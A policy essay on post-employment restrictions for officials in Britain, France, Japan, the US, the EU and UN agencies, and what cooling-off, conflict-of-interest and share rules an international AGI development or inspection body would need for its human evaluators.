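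American studies conflict as well. Some found that regulators, including patent examiners, were lenient towards companies they later joined. Others found that private employers hired the stricter inspectors and lawyers, presumably because strictness shows skill. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, point out a problem with studies that start from people who have already moved. An examiner who sincerely favours granting patents may appeal to companies that apply for them, without having changed any decisions to win a job.

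### Testing a cooling-off rule itself

Kalmenovitz and colleagues avoided this problem by studying officials who were still in government. In the US, senior officials may not lobby their old agency, or represent or advise foreign governments or political parties, for one year after leaving. Both bans apply only to officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so an official who wants to stay attractive to future employers can escape them by earning slightly less.

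The researchers obtained payroll records for 22 million federal employees and looked for salaries clustered just below the threshold. They found significant clusters at 33 agencies, including the main financial regulators. They estimate that about half the staff at those agencies responded to the threshold, giving up around $6,400 a year on average. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, provided a check because its staff were exempt until 2013. Their salaries clustered below the threshold only after that.

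Researchers also used the change at the SEC to test whether the rule affected officials' work. Once it applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, probably because industry jobs had become less valuable to them and they had less reason to go easy on the industry. This is the strongest evidence here that a cooling-off rule can change what officials do before they leave. However, it comes from one agency, more enforcement is not necessarily better, and anything else that changed for senior SEC lawyers at that time could have contributed.

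The clustering also shows a fault in rules triggered by salary, which officials can avoid by turning down a pay rise. Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect that a longer ban would encourage more of them to do so. A rule based on what someone worked on, like the French criminal test, is harder to escape that way, though an official might still avoid certain files.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that other American studies had mixed results. One study of public utility commissioners and another of state legislators found that restrictions had little effect, but a third, of congressional staff, found a significant effect.

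No comparable test exists for the British, French or Japanese rules. Incerti's job records start in 2009, after Japan's ban on arranging jobs took effect, so he had no earlier period for comparison. One of his results might still bear on the lobbying ban. Nonprofits gained nothing measurable from officials who had just retired, but they received more valuable contracts when their directors included former officials, counting those who had left government years before. Incerti suggests that officials wait out a two-year ban on joining bodies they dealt with, but the 2007 reform had dropped Japan's two-year permission rule for jobs, leaving a two-year ban on lobbying. Perhaps officials join at once but can help only after the ban ends. Or directors may be more useful than the average new retiree, in which case the pattern has nothing to do with the law.

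Bad publicity may also change behaviour, though not always as critics want. Hotori found that ten people who headed the finance ministry's inspection department between 1983 and 1993 did not join private banks, presumably because of press criticism. Five of them instead took top jobs elsewhere in finance, including at a securities firm and the Osaka stock exchange.

### Do the rules drive people away?

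Officials and reviewers often warn that restrictions hurt recruitment, as Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission did in July 2026. The numerical evidence is thin, but it suggests that mild restrictions deter few people. Using an economic model built from their payroll results, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the one-year US restrictions to two years would reduce the supply of people willing to work for the federal government by 0.13% and regulators' leniency by 0.5%. Abolishing the restrictions would increase recruitment by 0.2% and leniency by 1.7%. *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary on the website of Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, gives somewhat different figures, including a rise of only 0.07% in recruitment if the restrictions ended, but the effect on recruitment is tiny in both versions.

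These are predictions from a model rather than counts of people who turned down government jobs. They are averages for a huge workforce in which most people will never reach the salary threshold, and the restriction they cover leaves former officials free to take almost any job. The effect of a three-year ban on joining an entire industry may not be as small, especially for people such as software engineers, whose skills are most in demand there.

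The payroll study directly shows one drawback. The staff who stayed below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. The government therefore lost some of its better candidates for senior posts even while they still worked there. These staff were also more likely to leave government eventually, often for lobbying. This doesn't show that the rule made them leave sooner, since people who already plan to leave have the most reason to protect their prospects.

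The evidence for a larger deterrent effect is mainly testimony. Incerti interviewed 19 current and former officials and executives in Tokyo between 2019 and 2022. Several told him that the promise of a later job was one of the few ways left to attract talented graduates, who could earn far more in finance or technology. He also quotes the head of the British government's legal department, who said in 2024 that she was "all in favor of the so-called revolving door" because it helped with recruitment. These people know their recruits, but they also benefit from looser rules, as employers or future job-seekers.

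Incerti cites a 2022 survey of Japanese officials in which those in their twenties and thirties who wanted to leave most often blamed low pay and a lack of career growth. This suggests that later private-sector jobs matter to recruitment mostly because salaries are poor. A government that restricts those jobs might make up for some of the loss by paying officials more.

France has some of the tightest rules, but its officials still move to private employers. The Cour des comptes found that 27% of the finance ministry's elite inspectors and 29% of the state's mining engineers were working in the private sector in January 2024. Of the former students of ENA, the school that trained France's top administrators, 22% had worked in business at some point, but only 8% had left public service for good. Binding review therefore does not stop movement altogether, though these figures don't measure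 how many graduates it deterred from applying to the civil service.

The French state makes exceptions where it competes hardest for staff. Hospital doctors and researchers have more flexible rules on moving to private work or combining it with a public job. The Cour des comptes, the state auditor, believes that public hospitals could not fill some posts without this flexibility, though this is a judgement rather than an estimate from data.

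Loose rules also cost money, although the amount is no easier to calculate. Jones cites one observer's estimate that Japan's network of foundations and semi-public bodies, many of which employ retired officials, has cost taxpayers ¥12 trillion. Some of that money presumably paid for useful work, so the figure is best read as an upper bound on waste. The Drexel summary estimates that abolishing the US restrictions would save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs, because regulators would be more lenient. The model does not measure how much good the regulations do, so it cannot show whether the public would lose from that leniency.

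## What rules do international organisations set for departing staff?

International organisations have much less power over former staff than governments do. They have no criminal law of their own, and their former staff may live in any of dozens of countries. International officials are also generally immune from national courts for their official acts, so national prosecutors can rarely charge them over favours done in office unless the organisation lifts the immunity. The Joint Inspection Unit (2017), which inspects UN agencies, concluded that none of them had the legal power to enforce restrictions on former staff or the means to monitor what those staff did next.

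A government may also hope for a favour from an official. An official who wants a post in a ministry at home has a reason to please that ministry, much as a buyer may want to please a supplier. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* state that "it is understood" that governments will not unduly influence officials, including those seeking government jobs, but set no penalty for governments that do. The UN General Assembly approved the current version with effect from 1 January 2026, as Garwe reported in *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System* (2026).

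A few organisations restrict moves between their staff and the national delegations that oversee them. At UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, delegates on the governing body must wait 24 months before joining the staff. The OECD makes delegates wait 12 months, and its staff must wait as long before representing their governments on its council. UN staff representatives complained to the Joint Inspection Unit about senior officials who campaigned for political posts in their home countries while still in office.

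### The European Union's staff rules

The European Union has its own courts and a detailed staff law, so its rules are firmer than most. Article 16 of its Staff Regulations requires former officials to tell their old institution about any job they intend to take within two years of leaving, according to a summary by IEU Monitoring (2024). The institution may forbid the job or attach conditions. For the first 12 months after senior officials leave, it must, in principle, bar them from lobbying former colleagues on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service.

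According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case OI/3/2021/KR*, EU courts allow an institution to forbid a departing official from taking a job if it relates to the official's work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. A conflict that people could perceive is enough. This test is broader than the one in French criminal law, which requires a specific official act involving the company concerned. EU institutions have wide discretion over whether to use this power, but any restriction must be proportionate because EU law protects the right to work.

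### The defence agency chief who joined Airbus

The European Defence Agency helps EU governments develop and buy military equipment together. Article 18 of its staff rules closely follows article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations. Jorge Domecq was the agency's chief executive from February 2015 to 31 January 2020. In July 2020 he applied for permission to take two jobs at Airbus, one of Europe's largest arms makers, as head of public affairs in Spain and strategic adviser to Airbus Defence and Space.

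According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2021), the former EDA chief would advise the Airbus division's chief executive, Dirk Hoke, who had lobbied him while he ran the agency. *Former EDA chief joined Airbus Security & Defence Spain without authorisation* (2021), by the campaign group ENAAT, alleges that he started work before he had permission.

The agency approved both jobs. The European Defence Agency's *2020 Annual Report on implementation of Article 18* gives the reason that there was "no established conflict" with its interests that could justify a ban. It set three conditions:

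- Until 31 January 2021, Domecq should not contact the agency's staff to lobby on matters he had been responsible for.
- Until 31 January 2022, he should stay out of any Airbus decision or task concerning the agency's activities.
- Until 31 January 2022, he should not contact Airbus's Brussels office about matters concerning the agency.

The first condition was no stricter than the lobbying limit that normally applies to every senior leaver, and half its term had passed by the time he applied.

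The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU bodies. Emily O'Reilly, who then held the post, opened an inquiry in February 2021 and found two instances of maladministration. First, the agency's conditions were too weak. The ban on lobbying was too short and covered only contacts with the agency's own staff, although Domecq had also dealt with matters concerning other EU institutions. Second, the agency should have forbidden him to take the adviser's job, which involved contributing his experience to Airbus's strategy towards NATO, the EU and individual countries. A ban on contacts would hardly affect that work.

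The agency accepted O'Reilly's recommendations for future cases but did not fully accept her findings. It asked what effective monitoring would involve for an organisation with its resources, since it could not cut a former employee's pension. It also asked how it could ban a former employee from lobbying other institutions, which are separate legal entities. O'Reilly suggested it could have sent its decision to the European Commission and the Council and invited them to take their own measures. She also suggested promptly publishing information about senior leavers' jobs.

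She proposed a stricter test for future cases. If a senior official's new job could conflict with the agency's interests, the agency should temporarily forbid it unless the agency can set conditions that reduce the risks enough and can credibly monitor and enforce them. Applied literally, this test would rule out many jobs that Britain and France approve, since neither country can reliably check what former officials say in private.

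The European Defence Agency said in 2021 that it lacked the resources for an ethics officer, but it has since appointed one, according to its *2025 Annual Report on implementation of Article 18*. Senior staff who leave must now apply to the agency before starting a new job and give it at least 30 days to decide. The ethics officer consults the personnel department and the staff committee and drafts a decision, which the deputy chief executive then assesses. If the applicant is the chief executive, the Head of the Agency, who is the EU's foreign policy chief, makes the final decision.

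Domecq's successor, Jiří Šedivý, left on 30 April 2025 and returned to the Czech foreign ministry. He applied on 28 April to start on 26 May, which gave the agency slightly less than its 30 days. It approved the move on 21 May, saying the job did not conflict with its interests. Few people would want to stop a diplomat from going home, but the Czech government, a member of the agency, has its own interests in European arms projects, which the published summary does not discuss.

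Other EU agencies differ significantly in the conditions they impose on such moves and how they monitor compliance. The European Ombudsman found this after reviewing the policies of 15 agencies and inspecting 54 case files from nine of them. O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, then issued guidelines to all of them. *Letter from the European Ombudsman to the Chief Executive* (Anjinho, 2026) recommends sending any conditions directly to the new employer and giving the leaver a list of the matters to avoid. It also recommends that agencies consider cutting off a staff member's access to files as soon as they learn that the person plans to leave for another job.

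### How the United Nations restricts its buyers

The UN's main restrictions on departing staff apply to those who worked on procurement. The United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006), in force since January 2007, cover anyone in its Secretariat who was substantially involved in a purchase, from drafting the specifications to auditing the process. For one year after leaving, they may not take a job or any payment from a supplier they dealt with in their last three years. For two years, they may not contact the UN on anyone's behalf about procurement matters they were responsible for.

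The rules also apply before staff leave. The United Nations' *Post-employment Restrictions*, a training page for buyers, describes an imaginary procurement officer who researches the market for trucks. A manufacturer wins the contract and, impressed by her negotiating skills, offers her a job. Under the 2006 rules, she would have to report the offer and stop dealing with the company until her head of office told her otherwise. She could not accept the job for a year after leaving, even if she had done the manufacturer no favours.

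If she took the job anyway, the UN could put a note in her file recommending that it never employ her again. That is a weak threat to someone who has just found better-paid work. The UN has more power over the manufacturer, which it can suspend or remove from its list of approved suppliers.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bars former procurement staff from joining its suppliers for two years and includes the ban in its supply contracts. Its country offices have disqualified a few companies for hiring former staff too soon. But the Joint Inspection Unit found no mention of the ban in UNICEF's personnel manual or standard employment contract, so staff may have known less about it than suppliers did.

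Penalties for suppliers do not work against a government, or against a company that an agency inspects but does not buy from. The Joint Inspection Unit therefore recommended putting restrictions on later jobs into employment contracts, to give organisations a basis for legal action. UN organisations supported this only in part. In the United Nations' *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest* (2018), they objected that UN pay does not compensate people for giving up later jobs, that they lacked the resources to monitor former staff, and that the clauses might put off specialists on short contracts, for whom competition is intense.

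They fairly pointed out that the inspectors had offered no analysis showing that such clauses work, but gave no figures for how many recruits they expected to lose.

### Seven-year careers at two inspection agencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. According to the Joint Inspection Unit, for two years the IAEA's suppliers may not hire its former staff to work in the same technical area, and former staff who set up a company may not compete for the agency's contracts. The restriction on hiring is wider than the UN Secretariat's because it applies even if the person never dealt with the supplier. But it covers companies that sell to the IAEA, and an inspector's most sensitive knowledge may be about the plants he or she has visited.

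The IAEA normally limits careers to seven years, which affects how it handles conflicts of interest. When staff ask to take part in outside activities, such as conferences organised by private companies, its ethics adviser considers their need to stay employable. Because most staff will soon need another job, the agency has a reason to tolerate contact with possible future employers.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries keep to the treaty banning these weapons, has a similar limit. Professional staff may serve at most seven years in total, with few exceptions, and OPCW (2025) reaffirmed this rule. The limit does not apply to language or support staff, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023).

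The limit prevents a small group from holding the same posts for decades and regularly opens jobs to people from other member states. It also makes an exchange like amakudari harder to sustain, because most of an inspector's colleagues will soon have left too.

The drawback is that every OPCW inspector has to look for another job, often in mid-career. Likely employers include the chemical companies and national governments that the OPCW inspects. An inspector in her sixth year may therefore have the same reason to be lenient as a British or French official planning to leave, and this applies to nearly everyone at the OPCW. The organisation also keeps losing people it has trained.

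Member states have responded by making exceptions. In 2014 they let the director-general rehire former inspectors (OPCW, 2022), and a later decision called this "a critical requirement" for continuity (OPCW, 2019). The OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* limits rehired inspectors to three years of service and requires them to coach others.

In 2023 OPCW member states also agreed that, in exceptional circumstances, up to ten people could stay beyond the usual seven years, through one-year extensions totalling no more than three years (OPCW, 2023). Some delegations blocked a wider plan to rehire former staff because it might further disadvantage regions that already had too few staff at the organisation.

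The OPCW's executive council adopted a version of that plan in March 2025. Former staff can now compete for up to 20 posts, normally after at least three years away, and serve another seven years, but they can return this way only once. The council will review the policy in 2027. Under the decision, the director-general must consider competence, integrity, geography and gender balance, but there is no specific condition about whom applicants worked for while away. Unless ordinary recruitment checks prevent it, someone could spend three years at a chemical company and come back to a post that involves inspecting the industry.

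### A French official's move to a UN agency

National rules do not always cover moves into international organisations. In June 2025 the French High Authority, HATVP, considered an official's planned move to the UN Population Fund. Her contract was with Expertise France, a company owned by the French state's development agency, and the company would place her at the fund. On paper, she was therefore joining a company under a private-law contract, which is the kind of move the High Authority reviews.

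The High Authority looked at what she would do, whom she would report to, and how she would be recruited and paid. It concluded that she would in practice be working for the fund, which is part of the UN and does not compete in a market. The post was therefore not private work, and the High Authority had no power to rule on it.

That is a reasonable reading of a law about private employers, and nothing in the case suggests that the move was improper. But it lets an official join an international body without this check, even if the body deals with her old ministry. The gap may matter more when she leaves the international body. If she had given up her French post and stayed at the fund for four years, she could join a company without asking the High Authority, because France's duty to ask permission lasts only three years. The fund's own restrictions, as the Joint Inspection Unit described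 them, mainly cover procurement staff and the heads of audit and evaluation.

Japan's ban on ministries arranging jobs has a similar gap, so a ministry can openly place its own people in an international organisation.

### Staff on loan from governments

Many people who work at international organisations never leave their national employer. The European Defence Agency uses "seconded national experts", who remain in their government's service and on its payroll. Its *Policy Officer Defence Industry Engagement* (2018) advertised one such post, which required clearance to read secret documents. Whoever took it would deal with arms companies for all the member states while one of them paid their salary. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also depends heavily on visiting scientists employed by universities and institutes elsewhere.

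Officials on loan from governments bring expertise that an organisation might not be able to afford, and they know how national ministries work. The risk is that their loyalty will be divided. Their government pays them and will decide on their next promotion, so it can influence them without offering them a job. The UN's standards forbid all staff, including those on loan, to take instructions from any government, but the organisation may find it hard to tell an instruction from a friendly call from their office back home.

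Cooling-off periods do not solve this problem, because seconded staff are meant to return to their governments. If an organisation banned them from returning to their ministries for two years, governments would stop lending them. Some governments also protect the right to return of people who formally leave to join an international body. The US regulation *5 CFR 352.401* does so for presidential appointees and elected officers who join the IAEA within 90 days of leaving their positions. This makes it easier to recruit senior people, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the US government.

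National representatives on the boards of EU agencies raise a similar difficulty. They often have access to confidential material but are not employees, so the agency may be unable to forbid them from taking a later job. Anjinho's guidelines advise the agency to assess the job and send a recommendation to the national authority that appointed the person.

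## What staffing rules would an international AGI body need?

No international organisation builds AGI or has the power to inspect the companies trying to build it. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (El Khyat, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*, 2026), but not the United States or China (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

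Later statements have not gone as far. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), offers other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute but proposes no new organisation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) describes a United Nations discussion forum for all 193 member states and a UN scientific panel on AI, but neither body carries out inspections.

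### What the published designs contain on staffing

Governments mostly talk about testing and oversight, but researchers have drawn up several detailed designs for bodies that would build AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite communications system. The research group describes the paper as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. Its earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that this precedent was underrated, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

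The new organisation would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including the choice of contractor, would need a two-thirds majority. Companies and individuals could buy non-voting shares. Member countries would agree to train other models that use more than 10^27 computing operations only with the organisation's approval and oversight.

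Neither the proposal nor the draft treaty contains rules on hiring, conflicts of interest or later jobs. Nothing in the draft would stop an official from helping to choose the contractor, owning shares in the project and joining the contractor a month later. Forethought discusses staff mainly as a source of bargaining power. It argues that sharing the project with other countries would help the United States recruit people who are reluctant to work for a government, and that those countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects.

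*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone but discusses in more detail who should oversee it. It proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Because the project might have absorbed most of the AI companies' staff, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members at organisations independent of those companies, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

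The paper addresses conflicts of interest directly only once, when it proposes keeping the analysts who track rival countries' progress apart from the teams building AGI, since builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It contains no rules on the jobs staff take after leaving or the shares they own.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed a European research body that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) would let the body's programme directors award grants and choose partners with few constraints, and predicts that the body will fail if ordinary hiring and procurement limits constrain it. Directors would first have to defend their plans to independent experts, and outside reviewers would check progress at agreed milestones. These reviews could catch a badly chosen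 grant, but the recipient might offer the director a job long after the last review.

### Building AI and inspecting it

A body that builds AGI would have much in common with a defence ministry. It would award very large contracts, perhaps to a single supplier, so the main danger would be that an official accepts a bad price or weak terms from a future employer, as Darleen Druyun did with Boeing. Engineers who left would also take with them technical knowledge that rival companies and foreign states want.

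An official at an inspection body could do a company a favour by passing an unsafe model or by delaying a competitor's model. Such favours might be harder to spot than in older kinds of inspection. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted. Unless monitoring devices in the chips could show this, much would depend on the evaluator's judgement, and colleagues might not be able to tell leniency from an honest difference of opinion.

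Forethought's organisation would do both jobs. An official could delay approval for a company that competes with the project's own contractor, then go to work for the contractor. Having separate staff for each job would reduce this risk but make inspections somewhat worse, because evaluators learn a lot from the people who build models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 report in which the US National Research Council declined to recommend separating the staff who assess risks from those who manage them, fearing that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse still favours a separate risk team for AGI because the stakes are so high.

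### An evaluator's job offer under three systems

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI company's new model and reports that it is safe to release. She then works on other companies' models. A year later, the first company offers her a job on its safety team. No country's rules were written for cases like hers, but the outcome would probably be quite different under the British, French and Japanese systems.

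Under Britain's rules, the official would have to apply for approval because she had dealt with the company in her last two years of service. Her own organisation would decide, unless she held a top post. It would consider whether the job might be a reward for a favourable report and what she knew about rival companies' unreleased models. It would probably tell her to wait some months, not to use inside information and not to lobby her old colleagues for up to two years. A strict reviewer could call the job unsuitable, since the guidance discourages people from joining a sector they regulated. If she took it anyway, the main consequence would be bad publicity.

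Under French rules, the reviewer would first ask whether the official had supervised or inspected the company by testing its model. She probably had if the company needed a test result before release, or if she had advised an authority on whether to allow the release. She would then risk committing a crime by joining the company within three years of her last official act involving it, so the reviewer would refuse the job for about two more years, whether or not her report was accurate.

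The answer is less clear if the company had volunteered for the test and no official decision depended on it. The criminal rule could still apply to her if she had given an opinion on a contract between the company and her employer. Otherwise the outcome would depend on the ethical test, and she might be allowed to take the job on condition that she stayed away from her former colleagues. Companies already let outsiders test their models by agreement, so an international body that copied the French rule would need to mention voluntary testing in it.

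In Japan, whether an official could take the job would depend mainly on who arranged it and when she discussed it. A serving colleague would break the law by recommending her to the company, and she would break it by seeking the job while the company had an interest in her duties. If she resigned before seeking the job and nobody in her office helped, she could start the next day, but for two years she could not press her old office to favour the company.

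None of the three systems deals well with what a departing official knows about companies other than her new employer. The British reviewer would at least consider that knowledge. The French criminal rule covers only her dealings with the new employer, so it would not stop her from taking one company's secrets to a competitor she had never tested. Japan would rely on its secrecy laws.

Now suppose that a defence contractor in one of the body's member states offers her a job on military AI, and that she has never dealt with the company. British reviewers would probably approve the job with conditions, but if she were a military officer, the Ministry of Defence would decide, apparently alone. In France she would pass the criminal test. The separate French control on work for foreign employers could apply for ten years if her post were on the secret list of sensitive positions, but not if the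 contractor held a French arms licence. In Japan she could accept at once, and if she were a colonel, the defence ministry could help her find the job.

All three countries would therefore tend to let an official take a job that could give one state's military knowledge of every tested model. A control on "foreign" employers, like the French one, would be hard to apply to an international body, because each member's defence industry is foreign to all the others.

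### Who should decide, and about whom

The choices discussed from here on are inferences from the national systems and existing international organisations, except where a named author suggests them.

The body should not decide for itself which jobs its departing officials may take. The European Defence Agency was too lenient when its former chief executive joined Airbus, and Britain's Ministry of Defence seems to refuse nobody. A panel outside the body's management could decide instead and have the power to refuse a move. Its members would not all need to be AI experts, because judges and auditors can establish who signed a report on which model.

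The method Hastings-Woodhouse describes for appointing the safety board could also suit such a panel. The president appoints up to five experts to the US board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, and the Senate confirms them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. No more than three members may belong to the same political party, and an international panel could similarly limit the number of members from any one country.

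A binding refusal has little effect if no court will enforce it. Courts in California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, generally do not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so member states would probably have to write the panel's powers into their own law. The state with the most AI companies would have the least reason to agree, and in Forethought's design that state also holds most of the votes.

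The panel should cover everyone who does the work, including soldiers and people on loan from governments. In Britain and France, two people who know the same secrets can go through different reviews because one of them serves in the military. An AGI body might have many military and intelligence staff. Forethought would build the body's membership around the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information.

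Governments that lend staff expect them back, and some would refuse to let an international panel rule on an officer's next posting. The panel could rule only on private jobs, not on returns to the home service. It would have to count any waiting period from the officer's last day at the body. Otherwise an officer could return home for a week, resign and join a contractor under weaker national rules.

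### Past employers, shares and arranged jobs

Staff can favour the company they came from as well as the one they hope to join. The French High Authority attaches conditions to most of the moves into government that it examines. An AGI body could set similar conditions, such as keeping an evaluator who had worked at OpenAI away from OpenAI's models for three years. If the body inspected five companies, the evaluator could still work on the other four. But in a project with a single contractor, someone who had to avoid that contractor would have almost nothing to do.

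The alternative is to recruit from outside the companies, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for the safety board. But a company may find it easier to mislead people who have never trained a frontier model. The outside groups also aren't fully independent of the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

A cooling-off period does not remove the conflict of interest that shares create. A researcher who joins the body from an AI company may own shares in that company worth more than she will ever earn as an official. If she approves the company's model, her shares may rise in value whether or not she returns to the company. The simplest rule is to make staff sell such shares before they start and forbid them to buy more. Under Forethought's plan, the ban would also have to cover shares in the project itself, at least for anyone who approves or delays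 its competitors.

Shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell because there may be few buyers. If the company buys them back, it can do the official a favour by offering a generous price. A forced sale might also cost a recruit millions if the shares later rose, so it could put off the people the body needs. Staff who cannot sell could instead stay out of decisions about the company. That would work for an evaluator but hardly for the head of the body, whose decisions affect every company.

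Governments may have a financial interest too. Under Forethought's proposal, members would receive a share of profits in proportion to their investment, so the states voting on whether a model is safe to deploy would earn more if it were deployed. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* presents wide international investment as a more practical and inclusive route than an Intelsat-style body, especially if AGI arrives soon. But if many governments and officials held shares in the developer, it would be harder to find a reviewer without a stake.

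The body also should not find jobs for its staff at companies it inspects or pays. Japan's education ministry evaded such a ban for years by using a retired official as a go-between, so the rule would have to cover anyone acting on the body's behalf, including former staff and member governments.

This ban could backfire if the body hired people for fixed terms. An evaluator whose contract was about to end, and who had no help finding another job, would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A separate office that advertised vacancies from all kinds of employers would be safer than informal help from managers, but judging by Japan's official job centre, it might place few people. Contracts longer than the chemical weapons inspectorate's seven years would reduce the pressure more, though members that wanted posts for their own nationals would have to wait longer for vacancies.

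### A small field with few employers

Few people can judge whether an advanced model is dangerous, and most of the jobs that use their skills are at a handful of companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people with experience in both AI and auditing are rare, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A three-year ban on working for any AI company would in effect bar former staff from their profession. The American estimate that one more year of restrictions would barely reduce recruitment was for a limit on lobbying, so it can't be applied to a ban this broad.

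A narrower rule would bar people only from joining companies they had tested, supervised or bought from. How much this helps depends on how the body assigns its staff. An evaluator who works on two of five companies could join the other three, subject to limits on using what she knows. If the body rotates its evaluators to keep them from getting too close to any one company, each will soon have tested all five and be barred from them all. The body would therefore have to either let evaluators become familiar with a few companies or restrict where they can work afterwards. Assigning two evaluators from different backgrounds to every test might be a reasonable compromise, since a lenient one would have to persuade the other, but it would take twice as many evaluators, who are scarce.

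The length of a restriction should depend on what the person knows, as it partly did for the British air commodore who joined Lockheed Martin. An AGI body might set limits like these.

| What the leaver knows | When it stops being sensitive | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for an unreleased model | When the company releases or abandons it | No work on a rival's competing model until then |
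| A company's training methods | When the company publishes them or the field moves on | No work on the same methods at a rival for about a year, with a review |
| The body's own secret tests | When the body replaces them | No work on preparing models for those tests until then |
| How the body protects its models from theft | When it changes the protection | No related security work elsewhere until then |
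| How a model could help someone make a weapon | Perhaps never | Permanent secrecy, but no ban on jobs |

Limits of this sort can reveal the information they are meant to protect. If an evaluator may not work on a certain kind of model until another company releases its own, her new employer learns that a release is coming. The panel could avoid this by choosing from a few standard periods, such as six, 12 or 24 months, and keeping its reasons secret, but some people would then wait longer than necessary. An evaluator also cannot forget that a certain approach failed. And it would still be hard to separate a company's secrets from the general skill she gains by studying many models.

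People who must wait before joining a private employer should be paid while they wait, which would answer one of the United Nations organisations' objections to restrictions. If 50 evaluators left an inspection body in a year and each waited a year on $300,000, the body would pay $15 million, roughly the annual budget of the French High Authority. A body that built AGI could afford such payments much more easily. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and paying 500 leavers $500,000 each for a year would cost $250 million, or 0.025% of that.

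Official pay may still fall far short of a company's offer. A researcher who turns down $2 million a year to stay at home on $300,000 will not feel compensated. Paying scarce experts to do nothing is also wasteful, so the body could let them teach, do published safety research or work for a national testing institute while they wait. The panel would have to check who funds the university or institute, since a company could hire someone indirectly by funding a post there.

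### Penalties for employers

A company that recruits an evaluator too early is easier to punish than the evaluator, who may live in any country. A body that builds AGI could suspend contractors that recruit its evaluators too early, as the United Nations can suspend its suppliers. An inspection body could make compliance a condition of its approvals. Forethought's proposed organisation, for example, would have the power to approve large training runs outside the project.

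Suspending a contractor for breaking a hiring rule is a weak threat when only a few companies can do the work, and it would stop a project that depends on that contractor. Refusing to approve a safe model because its maker broke a hiring rule would also undermine the principle that approvals depend on safety. Fines are more credible if they are much larger than the salary and shares in the job offer. The body could also bar the recruit from any work that it pays for or inspects, which would remove most of the benefit of hiring them early.

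The body would still need a way to detect breaches. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protected channels for staff and contractors to report safety concerns, with a representative to protect their anonymity. They could use the same channels to report improper calls from former colleagues. But they may be reluctant to report a friend, particularly if they hope to join the same company.

### When the next employer is a government

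Governments may want an AGI body's staff as much as companies do. An evaluator on loan from an intelligence agency might learn how another member state's best model works, then go home and help build a competing model or attack the original. A rule on private jobs would not cover him, because he could do all this without taking a bribe or even changing employer.

Members could agree that staff who had seen another country's secrets would stay out of military and intelligence work on similar systems for a set period. They could also require staff to report job approaches from governments, as UN procurement staff must report approaches from suppliers. But a major power seems unlikely to keep such an agreement in a crisis. Breaches would be hard to detect because intelligence agencies do not publish their staff lists. Penalties would also be hard to impose. Under Forethought's plan, the United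 States would host half the body's computers, so the body could hardly fine or expel it.

Limits on access during service would therefore protect members better than promises about what staff do afterwards. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and dividing them among the founding members so that two thirds of those members would have to agree to unlock them. An inspection body could similarly let each evaluator see only what a test requires, and never leave one country's nationals alone with another country's model. Tests would take longer, and an evaluator who saw only part of a system might miss a danger that someone with full access would notice.
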